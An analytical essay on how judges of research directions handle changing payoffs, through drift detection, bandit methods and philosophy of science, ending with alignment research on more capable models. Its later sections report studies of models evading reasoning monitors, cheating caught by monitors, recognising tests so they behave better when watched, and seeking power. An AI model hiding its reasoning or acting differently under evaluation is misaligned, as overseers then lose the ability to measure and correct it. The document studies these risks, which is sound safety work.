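A research judge that relies on old findings will choose badly if those findings have stopped working. But if people have only stopped citing them, the findings may still be useful for identifying good projects, even though a judge trained on citations would learn to undervalue them.

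### How long results about one model stay useful

Much AI research produces findings about particular language models, and those findings can stop being useful when researchers switch to new models. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked how scientists used 62 models in their methods from 2019 to 2025. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about 4 years, compared with 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Use stayed above half its peak for 23% less time with each later year of release. At that rate, this time halves about every 2.7 years.

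These estimates exclude models whose use was still rising, which makes recent lifespans look shorter. But 57 of the 62 models had already peaked, and the trend remained when Trišović required longer periods of observation. A more important limit is that the study measures adoption, and scientists may stop using a model even though what they learned from it still holds for its successors.

Some of this learning may not carry over to newer models. Trišović cites a 2025 study in which judges trained to assess output from current models did poorly on output from newer ones. Those judges graded answers rather than research proposals, but a research judge trained on experiments with old models could have the same weakness.

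The tests that provide outcomes can also become obsolete quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test based on published papers, to saturating it fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes this as a wider pattern, in which tests meant to stay difficult for years last only months.

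Age alone is a poor guide to which findings to discard. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication, but it warns that this does not make the findings obsolete. A 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence of what happened at the time, while a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if nobody reported the software used to run the model. Developers choosing how much past data to keep therefore need to know which results depended on the newest models of the time. A measured effect of better training data might hold for several generations of models, while a ranking of those models could be out of date within months.

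## How to detect a change and adjust to it

A judge that relies on old outcomes may be out of date, but ignoring them makes its estimates noisier because it has less evidence. If a field changes slowly and steadily, a short formula gives the best compromise.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a funder estimates a direction's success rate by averaging its last n outcomes. If each outcome has noise variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n. Suppose also that the true rate moves by δ from one outcome to the next. The outcomes in the window are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true rate by about δn/2. The expected squared error is therefore

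σ²/n + (δn/2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The derivative with respect to n is −σ²/n² + δ²n/2, and setting it to zero gives the best window:

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

For a success rate near 30%, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the rate falls by two percentage points a year and the funder sees 20 outcomes a year, δ is 0.001. The best window is then about 75 outcomes, or a little under four years of records. The table compares this window with windows of one year and ten years, in percentage points.

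| Outcomes used | Error from noise | Error from lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| 75 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

If the rate fell five times as fast with the same number of outcomes, the best window would shrink to 26 outcomes and the typical error would rise to 11.1 points. Shortening the window limits the added error from faster change but does not remove it.

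The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows δ in advance. It also assumes steady drift. After a sudden break, the funder should use only the outcomes since the break, which requires knowing that one has happened.

### Detecting a break

In a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, the funder keeps a running score of disappointing results. Suppose tuning projects have succeeded 30% of the time and the funder wants to detect a fall to 15%. It adds 1 point for each failure and subtracts 4 for each success, never lets the score go below zero, and treats a score of 15 as an alarm. At a 30% success rate, each project changes the score by an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points, so the score usually stays near zero. At 15%, the score rises by an average of 0.25 points per project.

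Starting from zero, the score takes an average of 39 projects after the fall to reach the alarm level of 15. If nothing has changed, it takes an average of 336 projects to produce a false alarm. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

To set up this test, the funder must know the old success rate and decide what size of fall to look for. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced a method, ADWIN, that needs neither. It adds each new outcome to a window, then compares the averages of the window's older and newer parts at different cut points. If the averages at any cut point differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest outcomes and checks again. The window therefore grows while the data look stable and shrinks after a change.

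For outcomes between 0 and 1, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/α) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of outcomes in the two parts, n is their sum, and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each check. With 500 outcomes in each part, m is 250. If α is 5%, ln(4n/α) is ln(80,000), or 11.3, and the threshold is √(11.3/500), or 0.15.

ADWIN needs about 500 outcomes on each side of the break to detect a fall from 30% to 15%. Even then, its chance of detecting the fall is only about 50%, because noise will push the observed gap below 15 points roughly as often as above it. A field that finishes 50 projects a year would need ten years of results from before the break and ten from after it. The fall from 30% to 10% in the funder example requires about 270 outcomes on each side, which would take more than 13 years per side at 20 projects a year.

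ADWIN needs so many outcomes because its guarantee covers any pattern of outcomes between 0 and 1 and every possible date for the break. Its actual false alarm rate is usually well below 5%, so other tests can need fewer than 500 outcomes. If people suspect a particular date, such as the release of a new tool, they can test only that date by comparing the results before and after it. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, 118 outcomes on each side give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The same field would collect 118 outcomes in less than two and a half years after the break.

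Recording the size of each gain, instead of only success or failure, also reduces the number of outcomes needed to detect a change. Suppose a project succeeds when its benchmark gain clears a fixed bar, and gains follow a normal distribution with a constant spread. A fall in the success rate from 30% to 15% then means that the average gain has dropped by about half a standard deviation. If the funder records each gain, the planned comparison needs 60 outcomes on each side instead of 118. Faster results could save much more time, since automated training runs that take two hours could supply 60 results within a week. But several runs from one project are not independent evidence, and a quick measure may miss a change in the final payoff.

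The funder also has to test each direction separately, because the swap in the example leaves the overall success rate unchanged. If a field spreads 50 projects a year over ten directions, each direction gets only five, and the CUSUM would take almost eight years to reach its alarm level. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

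### Choosing while payoffs change

No test can detect a change in the payoff of a research direction that nobody is trying, so a funder has to choose projects partly for what they will reveal. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In each round, a player chooses one of several machines, called arms, and sees only that machine's payoff. In research, each arm is a direction and each round is a project. The player must balance exploitation, choosing the arm that has done best, against exploration, trying others to learn about them. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the arm that is best at the time.

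A common strategy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff and chooses the highest total. One version for payoffs between 0 and 1 is

average payoff + √(ln t / 2N)

where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the player has chosen that arm. Suppose a funder has backed 80 tuning projects, of which 30% succeeded, and 20 data-collection projects, of which 10% succeeded. Tuning scores 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47 and data collection scores 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44, so the next project goes to tuning. After 30 more tuning projects with the same success rate, both directions score 0.45, and the funder is about to try data collection again.

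With this rule, retries of a poor direction become rarer over time, because their total number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that a strategy that tries an arm this rarely must take a long time to detect some breaks. Its regret over T rounds can then be at least of order T/ln T, almost as bad as never learning. The paper also proves that no strategy can guarantee regret of lower order than √T when breaks can occur.

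Two versions of UCB adapt to changing payoffs by discounting or dropping old outcomes. Sliding-window UCB uses only outcomes from the last τ rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past outcome by a factor γ in each round, so with γ = 0.99 the weights add up to about 100. In both versions, when the player stops trying an arm, the evidence about it fades and its uncertainty bonus rises until the player tries it again.

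For payoffs between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2√(T ln T / b), where T is the number of projects and b is the number of breaks. A field that expects four breaks in 1,000 projects would use the last 83. Sliding-window UCB then tries every direction at least once in every 83 projects. These trials take up few of the projects when there are two directions, but about half of them when there are 40.

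In one of Garivier and Moulines's simulations, three arms had success rates of 50%, 30% and 40% for 10,000 rounds, except that the third arm's rate jumped to 90% between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Ordinary UCB detected the jump quickly because it was still trying the third arm occasionally. When that arm's rate fell back, ordinary UCB took a very long time to return to the first arm, since the third arm's average still included its 2,000 good rounds. The two adapted versions recovered much faster, but they had been tuned for the length of the test and the number of breaks, neither of which a research funder knows. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) reports that no fixed window gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth rate of regret, even with at most one break. Shortening the window removes misleading results sooner but also discards more useful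 ones.

Many changes in research are gradual, so counting breaks is not always a sensible measure of change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead use a variation budget V. In each round, they take the largest change in any arm's expected payoff, and V is the most that these changes can add up to. The swap in the funder example uses 0.2 of the budget, whether it happens in one day or over ten years. With K arms, the lowest worst-case regret that any strategy can guarantee is of order

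(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The proof that no strategy can do better divides time into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the rest, but its lead is too small for the player to identify it reliably before the batch ends and the best arm is chosen again.

If V stays fixed while T grows, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, so a funder with a long enough record loses little. But if the field keeps changing at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the regret per round stays at a level proportional to (KV/T)^(1/3), however much experience the funder gains. Five times as much change per project raises that level by a factor of about 1.7, the same factor by which the error grew in the window example.

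The choice of forgetting method matters less. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that sliding windows, discounting and restarting at regular intervals can achieve regret of the best possible order under a variation budget. It also gives versions for payoffs with occasional extreme values, which would suit citation counts.

### Directions that wear out

Depletion calls for a different kind of memory, because a direction's payoff then falls only when people work on it. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies arms whose expected payoff never rises and may fall as the player chooses them more often. A player who knew all the payoffs would do best by always choosing the arm with the highest next payoff. Suppose successive projects in direction A yield 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and those in direction B yield 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A funder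 with six projects should put three in each direction, for a total of 42. Putting all six in A would yield 30, and putting all six in B would yield 27.

When payoffs are unknown and noisy, Levine and colleagues average the last M outcomes from each arm, however long ago they occurred. Sliding-window UCB instead discards results by age, so it wastes rounds rechecking arms that cannot have improved. In one test, the first arm's average payoff was always 0.5, while the second's was 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 afterwards. Their method beat ordinary, discounted and sliding-window UCB 100 times each.

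*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) improved on this by using many window lengths at once. Its method first compares the arms on their latest outcome and removes any that are clearly worse. It repeats this with the last two outcomes, the last three and so on, then chooses the least-used arm that remains. The method uses short windows to detect large recent falls and long ones to detect small differences. Its worst-case regret grows almost as slowly as the best possible regret for payoffs that never change. Depletion therefore adds little difficulty to research choice, at least if each result arrives before the next choice.

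Payoffs can also fall with time alone, as when a new model makes findings about an old one obsolete. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that performs close to the best possible level whether payoffs fall with time or with use, without requiring advance information about which is happening. But if both occur together, every strategy has some case in which it loses at least an eighth of the maximum payoff per round, no matter how long it runs.

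Suppose, for example, that a funder supports one project a year for ten years and chooses between two directions. Direction A yields 10 per project but may run out after five projects. Direction B yields 8 per project, but only during the first five years. If A will run out, the funder should start with B and switch to A after five years, for a total of 90, whereas starting with A yields only 50. If A will not run out, staying with A yields 100, and starting with B yields 90. The funder cannot find out whether A will run out until B has stopped yielding anything.

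All these strategies assume that payoffs never rise, so an arm's past results limit what it can yield next. A new instrument or a larger computing budget breaks that assumption. Seznec and colleagues explain that once payoffs can rise, old results are little help in predicting the next one, so a strategy has to explore actively, forget old results or test for changes.

New tools can also open directions that were not on the original list. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies a player with an unlimited supply of new arms whose payoffs fall with use. Its method drops an arm once the estimated payoff falls below a threshold, then starts a new one. The method suits a field where new directions are easy to open, but it never returns to an old one.

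### The price of a retry

In the funder example, giving a place to a data-collection project instead of a tuning project reduces expected successes by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.2. The earlier reserve of 4 places out of 20 therefore reduced expected successes by 0.8 a year. The benefit of the reserve depends on how often a neglected direction improves and how soon the funder notices.

If tuning projects start to fail, the funder can see this without running any extra tests. A change is harder to detect when tuning still succeeds 30% of the time but the success rate of data collection rises from 10% to 50%, perhaps because of a new instrument. Unless the funder retries data collection, it will keep getting 6 successes a year when it could get 10.

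Suppose it switches to data collection if at least three of eight retries succeed. The chance of switching is 3.8% if the success rate is still 10% and 86% if it has risen to 50%. The table assumes that the first eight retries after the rise reveal it.

| Retries a year | Yearly cost before the rise | Years to notice the rise | Successes lost before switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 4 a year, indefinitely |
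| 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

Retrying twice a year instead of once loses an extra 0.2 successes a year but saves 16 when the rise comes, so it is worthwhile if such a rise happens at least once every 80 years. Going from two retries to four is worthwhile if a rise happens at least once every 20 years, and going from four to eight only if one happens at least once every five. A few retries a year are therefore worthwhile even when changes are rare, but the benefit of each additional one shrinks quickly.

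Retries take up more of the funder's places as the number of neglected directions grows. With ten directions, a single retry of each would take half of the places every year. Several funders could divide the retries among themselves if they share the results, including the failures.

### Delays and changed conditions

The bandit strategies above assume that the player sees each payoff before choosing again. In the retry example, a two-year delay in learning results doubles the loss from 6.4 successes to 12.8 for a funder that makes four retries a year. A shorter window does not help, because it discards old results without adding newer ones.

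Retrying a research direction also tests it only under the conditions at the time. In the early 2000s, a funder could have paid for a small neural network project every year and got repeated disappointing results, because those projects would have lacked the data and processors behind the 2012 ImageNet result. It would make more sense to retry when the available data, tools or compute change than on a fixed schedule.

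None of these methods can predict a break that has no precedent. Windows, CUSUMs and bandits all rely on outcomes observed after the break, so they can only shorten the time a judge stays wrong.

### When to give up on a stagnating programme

Philosophers of science argued about the same decision around 1970, without the mathematics. Imre Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes, each built around a core of assumptions that its supporters protect from refutation. He called a programme progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to explain results that others had already found. This distinction seemed to offer a rational basis for switching programmes.

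Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard gives no practical advice without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so a scientist who has waited ten years can always argue for waiting one more, and any deadline is arbitrary. One of Lakatos's own examples shows the difficulty. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception, and most chemists eventually gave up the idea. In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, each with a weight close to a whole number.

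Lakatos conceded that it could be rational to stay with a degenerating research programme, as long as its supporters admitted how badly it was doing. He thought journals could still reject its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. Feyerabend replied that a standard that permits both staying and leaving does not guide anyone's choice.

Bandit models support Feyerabend on one point. If payoffs can rise again, no record of failure is long enough to justify abandoning a direction forever, and Garivier and Moulines's result quantifies the loss from trying it too rarely. But the models weaken his conclusion, because a funder does not have to choose between full support and none. It can cut a stagnating direction to an occasional project and restore its funding if the results improve. The funder then sets a retry rate instead of an arbitrary deadline, and it can defend that rate if it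 has some estimate of how often abandoned directions recover.

That estimate is the weak point, because programmes such as Prout's hypothesis and neural networks are well known because they recovered, while few people remember the ones that stagnated and never did. A count based on famous cases would therefore overstate the chance of recovery and justify far too many retries.

### Research systems that use these methods

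No known published system from 2025 or 2026 uses a drift detector, or a bandit designed for changing payoffs, to choose between research directions. The closest match uses such a bandit to choose between language models. *Ballad* (2026) describes an automated search for better problem-solving programs in which several language models can propose the next change. One version of the search chooses the model with sliding-window UCB, because a model that helps early may stop producing improvements later. This version has to retry any model it has not used within the window. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system described in *The Little Scientist* (2026), also uses a bandit to choose between language models.

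*ExpEvolve* (2026) comes closer to choosing research ideas. It uses UCB to decide which ideas to add to a program or remove from it, and reserves a minimum share of its attempts for random exploration. If the best score doesn't improve for a set number of rounds, it steers the language model away from ideas the top programs share. When every top program uses the same idea, the records contain no comparison to show whether it helps. This rule is simple, but a stalled score could mean that a direction is exhausted, that the search has been unlucky or that the benchmark is near its ceiling.

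*PrimeScientist* (2026) allocates effort across research directions using a tree search that accounts for experimental results and the remaining budget. It reports results equal to or better than those of a simpler research loop, with fewer complete research attempts. It aims to learn which directions are good as evidence accumulates, which is a different problem from tracking payoffs that change over the years.

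More sophisticated rules for choosing experiments do not always outperform simple ones. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) compared three ways of choosing the next type of experiment for an industrial recommender system: a fixed rotation, a bandit and the agent's own judgment. The types were combining earlier results, following one up and reproducing one. An agent chose the particular experiment in all three cases, and the fixed rotation remained competitive. The bandit used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each type from the evidence so far and picks the type with the highest draw. It counted an experiment as a success only if it set a new best score. New best scores become rarer as attempts accumulate, and standard Thompson sampling gives old successes the same weight as new ones, so the bandit may have been slow to respond when a type stopped being productive.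 The benchmark also used only experiments that people and agents had already chosen to run, so it could not test a neglected branch.

Other developers leave the decision to the agent. *AgentDiscover* (2026) argues that a search procedure designed by people could hold back a system meant to surpass them, so it lets a coding agent decide which earlier attempts to revisit and which directions to abandon. Such an agent could respond to a change that no fixed rule covers, but developers could not guarantee how often it would retry a direction.

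In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "drift" differently, to mean an agent's tendency to slide into small refinements of its current best result. They ran research on robot navigation in eleven parallel streams, once with a stored profile of a researcher's taste guiding the direction and once without it. Neither run drifted in this sense, and the run without the profile produced the best trained system. The profile did change what the agents explored, since only the run with the profile looked at ways of adapting a system after training. Because there was only one run of each kind, the comparison is weak evidence about the value of taste.

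The agents' record-keeping may be more useful for detecting change. Before each experiment, the agents had to record the result they expected and what would refute it, and they could not alter the entry afterwards. Developers who keep such records can run a CUSUM on the gap between predicted and actual results. This tests the judge itself as well as the research directions it recommends.

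## Whether alignment research judgment carries over to more capable models

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A safety method that worked on earlier models may fail on a much more capable one, and people may learn this only after the model has done serious harm.

Alignment researchers test methods on today's models but expect those methods to matter most on later ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the central challenge as finding work that researchers can do now and that will still help developers after AI has transformed the world. In the earlier notation, the payoff y of a method with features x also depends on the model generation g, so the relation to learn is P(y|x, g). Researchers have records only up to the current generation, N, but are choosing methods for generation N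 + 1 and beyond.

Some failures may not occur in current models. Suppose a method would stop models from concealing their plans, but today's models cannot conceal plans. They would show no concealment on a test with or without the method, so its measured gain would be zero. A judge trained on measured gains would rank the method below any fix for a common current fault, even if concealment became a serious problem one generation later.

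Other outcomes are dangerous to observe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely get feedback from real outcomes. A researcher trying to improve a model's coding can run the code it writes, but can't safely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would.

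### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested how far AI agents can get on the parts of alignment that are easy to measure (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They gave agents ten known failures to reduce, one at a time. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results.

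For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scored 40%, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

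The table gives the best overall score for each failure. It also lists the larger model on which Chen and colleagues later tried one of the leading methods.

| Failure | Model used by the agents | Gap closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Stating what it knows to be false | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
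| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Revealing private information | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Seeking power | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Making claims its source does not support | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2 |
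| Agreeing with a user's false belief | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2 |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to the larger models. In four cases, the larger model came from a different family, so those methods did not work only on one developer's models. The methods also did better than no training in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and grades the responses.

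This is good evidence that a method chosen on a small model can still work on a somewhat larger one. It is weaker evidence about research judgment, which involves ranking methods. The study tested only one method per failure on the larger model, so the rankings could have reversed with scale without anyone noticing. A larger model is also not the same as a later generation, and none of these models had more than 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long searches, agents reduced ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they developed their methods directly on those models.

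### Which gains carried over

Methods generalised only when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When one team worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests got similar results. A judge trained on single-benchmark gains would therefore learn from labels that are weak evidence of whether a method fixes the failure itself, even before the models change.

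Even the combined score became less informative near the top. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods with different ranks. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Stating falsehoods | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
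| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all of the improvement. The top-ranked method was no better than the middle one on falsehoods and only slightly better on hidden instructions. The audits covered only four methods per failure, which is too few to establish whether the benefit levels off. If it does, the benchmarks can help a judge avoid poor methods but not choose among good ones.

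### Human ideas and human directions

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had published on the relevant failure and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They add that the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Noise of that size could not explain the whole difference on falsehoods, where the agents' best methods closed an average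 of 85% of the gap across several runs and the human ideas closed 20%.

A fairer test of human judgment is whether it helps agents choose where to start. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began from one human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of searches had similar results. Agents given a human idea had to try it properly but could then abandon it, so the experiment tested the value of a human starting point, not of continued human guidance.

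The breadth of the agents' ideas did not predict their performance either. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where agents assigned different directions did much better than agents assigned none. The results may differ because each of the ten failures already had an established remedy. For agreement with false beliefs, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach from the published literature.

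The teams' methods also quickly became less varied. When five agents each started from a different human idea for resisting disguised requests, the variety of their methods, measured as entropy, was 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for teams sharing one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both kinds of team later fell to around 0.4 bits out of a possible 3. The result therefore provides little evidence about teams that keep working in different directions.

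The agents' reliance on known remedies could limit how well their judgment carries over to more capable models. In a test without internet access, agents that could read the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents without it closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. But if the agents' judgment comes largely from research on earlier models, it will help least with a failure that first appears in a later model, because there will be no literature to read and no benchmark to improve on.

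### A weaker model working on a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 develop training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

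This is closer to the situation alignment researchers care about, but the two models scored only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158. The agents also used the audit to guide their search, so the 65% partly measures how well they learned to satisfy that audit. Success in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, an idea from the weak-to-strong agents made no measurable difference in production training.

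The study did not test whether any of its gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use such training to make models more capable, and it could undo the earlier changes. The check on general ability was also coarse and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The revised title drops "reliably" from the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

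### Reading a model's reasoning

The value of an alignment research direction can change as models change. A person or another system can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so they reveal part of the actual computation. It also explains that developers could lose this advantage by changing the rewards used in training or by adopting designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

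OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra better aligned than Sol. OpenAI still monitors the model's reasoning, but concluded that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had helped write the 2025 paper.

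A judge fitted to monitoring results from 2025 would probably overrate a proposal for a better monitor of written reasoning. It might underrate work on keeping reasoning readable, because that work had little measurable benefit when reasoning was already readable. The same change in the models can make one research direction less valuable and a closely related one more valuable.

Researchers identified this risk more than a year before OpenAI's report by thinking about why monitoring worked and what could make it stop working. That supports the view that people can sometimes anticipate a method's failure even when its past results don't reveal it. But a warning that a method is fragile is hard to score as a forecast, because it doesn't specify when the method will fail or by how much.

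The August 2026 study depends on the same condition. Its monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### When models recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that this can change how they behave. A benchmark may then stop measuring ordinary behaviour even if its questions and scoring stay the same.

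Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2%. If a later model has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two thirds, while the rate in ordinary use is still 10%.

This is a change in the measure of success, m in the earlier notation. Relabelling old results to correct for it is hard because researchers would need to know which tests each model had recognised. The change also makes comparisons between methods unreliable, because researchers would label a method a successful safety method even if it only made a model better at spotting tests.

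In their work on Opus 4.8 and the larger open models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to recognise tests. This protects comparisons between methods on one model, but it does not correct comparisons between generations if the newer model recognises more tests from the start.

### Whether small steps are enough

One response to this drift is to increase capability in small steps. In a plan associated with the alignment researcher Jan Leike, each generation of AI systems helps people align the next, slightly more capable one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers automating alignment research an especially important way to use AI labour on the alignment problem, and examines how it could fail.

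The best argument for small steps is that neighbouring generations should resemble each other. Suppose a method's benefit falls by 5 percentage points with each generation. A team that measures it once and relies on the result for ten generations will overestimate the benefit by 50 points, while a team that measures it every generation is never more than 5 points off. The second team also gains more capable assistants as the problem gets harder.

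Relying on repeated measurement is risky because any assessment in the chain could miss a serious fault. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one miss in 20 generations would be 33%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the change may be sudden. In his view, a system's abilities can spread quickly to new areas because the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans wherever they occur, but nothing corrects the system's goals in the same way. He compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Methods that kept weaker systems aligned could therefore fail just as the systems became much more capable.

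If Soares is right, there is a structural break between two generations of models, and earlier results give little warning of it. Increasing computing power gradually would not help if a small increase could still change behaviour greatly. The comparison with evolution is disputable, since developers can inspect and retrain a system during its development. Both sides would expect successful transfer between small models before such a break, so the August 2026 results do not settle the matter.

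### Work that people cannot check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if every step is small and no AI agent tries to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They count choosing between research directions as one of these tasks, so their argument applies to research judgment.

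Two other tasks of this kind are deciding what a test result implies about real behaviour and combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions.

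Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers. Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of error and reviewers notice eight. Training removes those eight, so the work improves, but the reviewers now find nothing wrong and may conclude that no errors remain.

Scientists in other fields correct such misjudgments through repeated tests. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt if a wrong assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system.

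Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but do not measure how often such errors occur, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Their view is compatible with the August 2026 study, which deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can score. The important disagreement is over how much alignment work researchers can turn into tasks that benchmarks can score.

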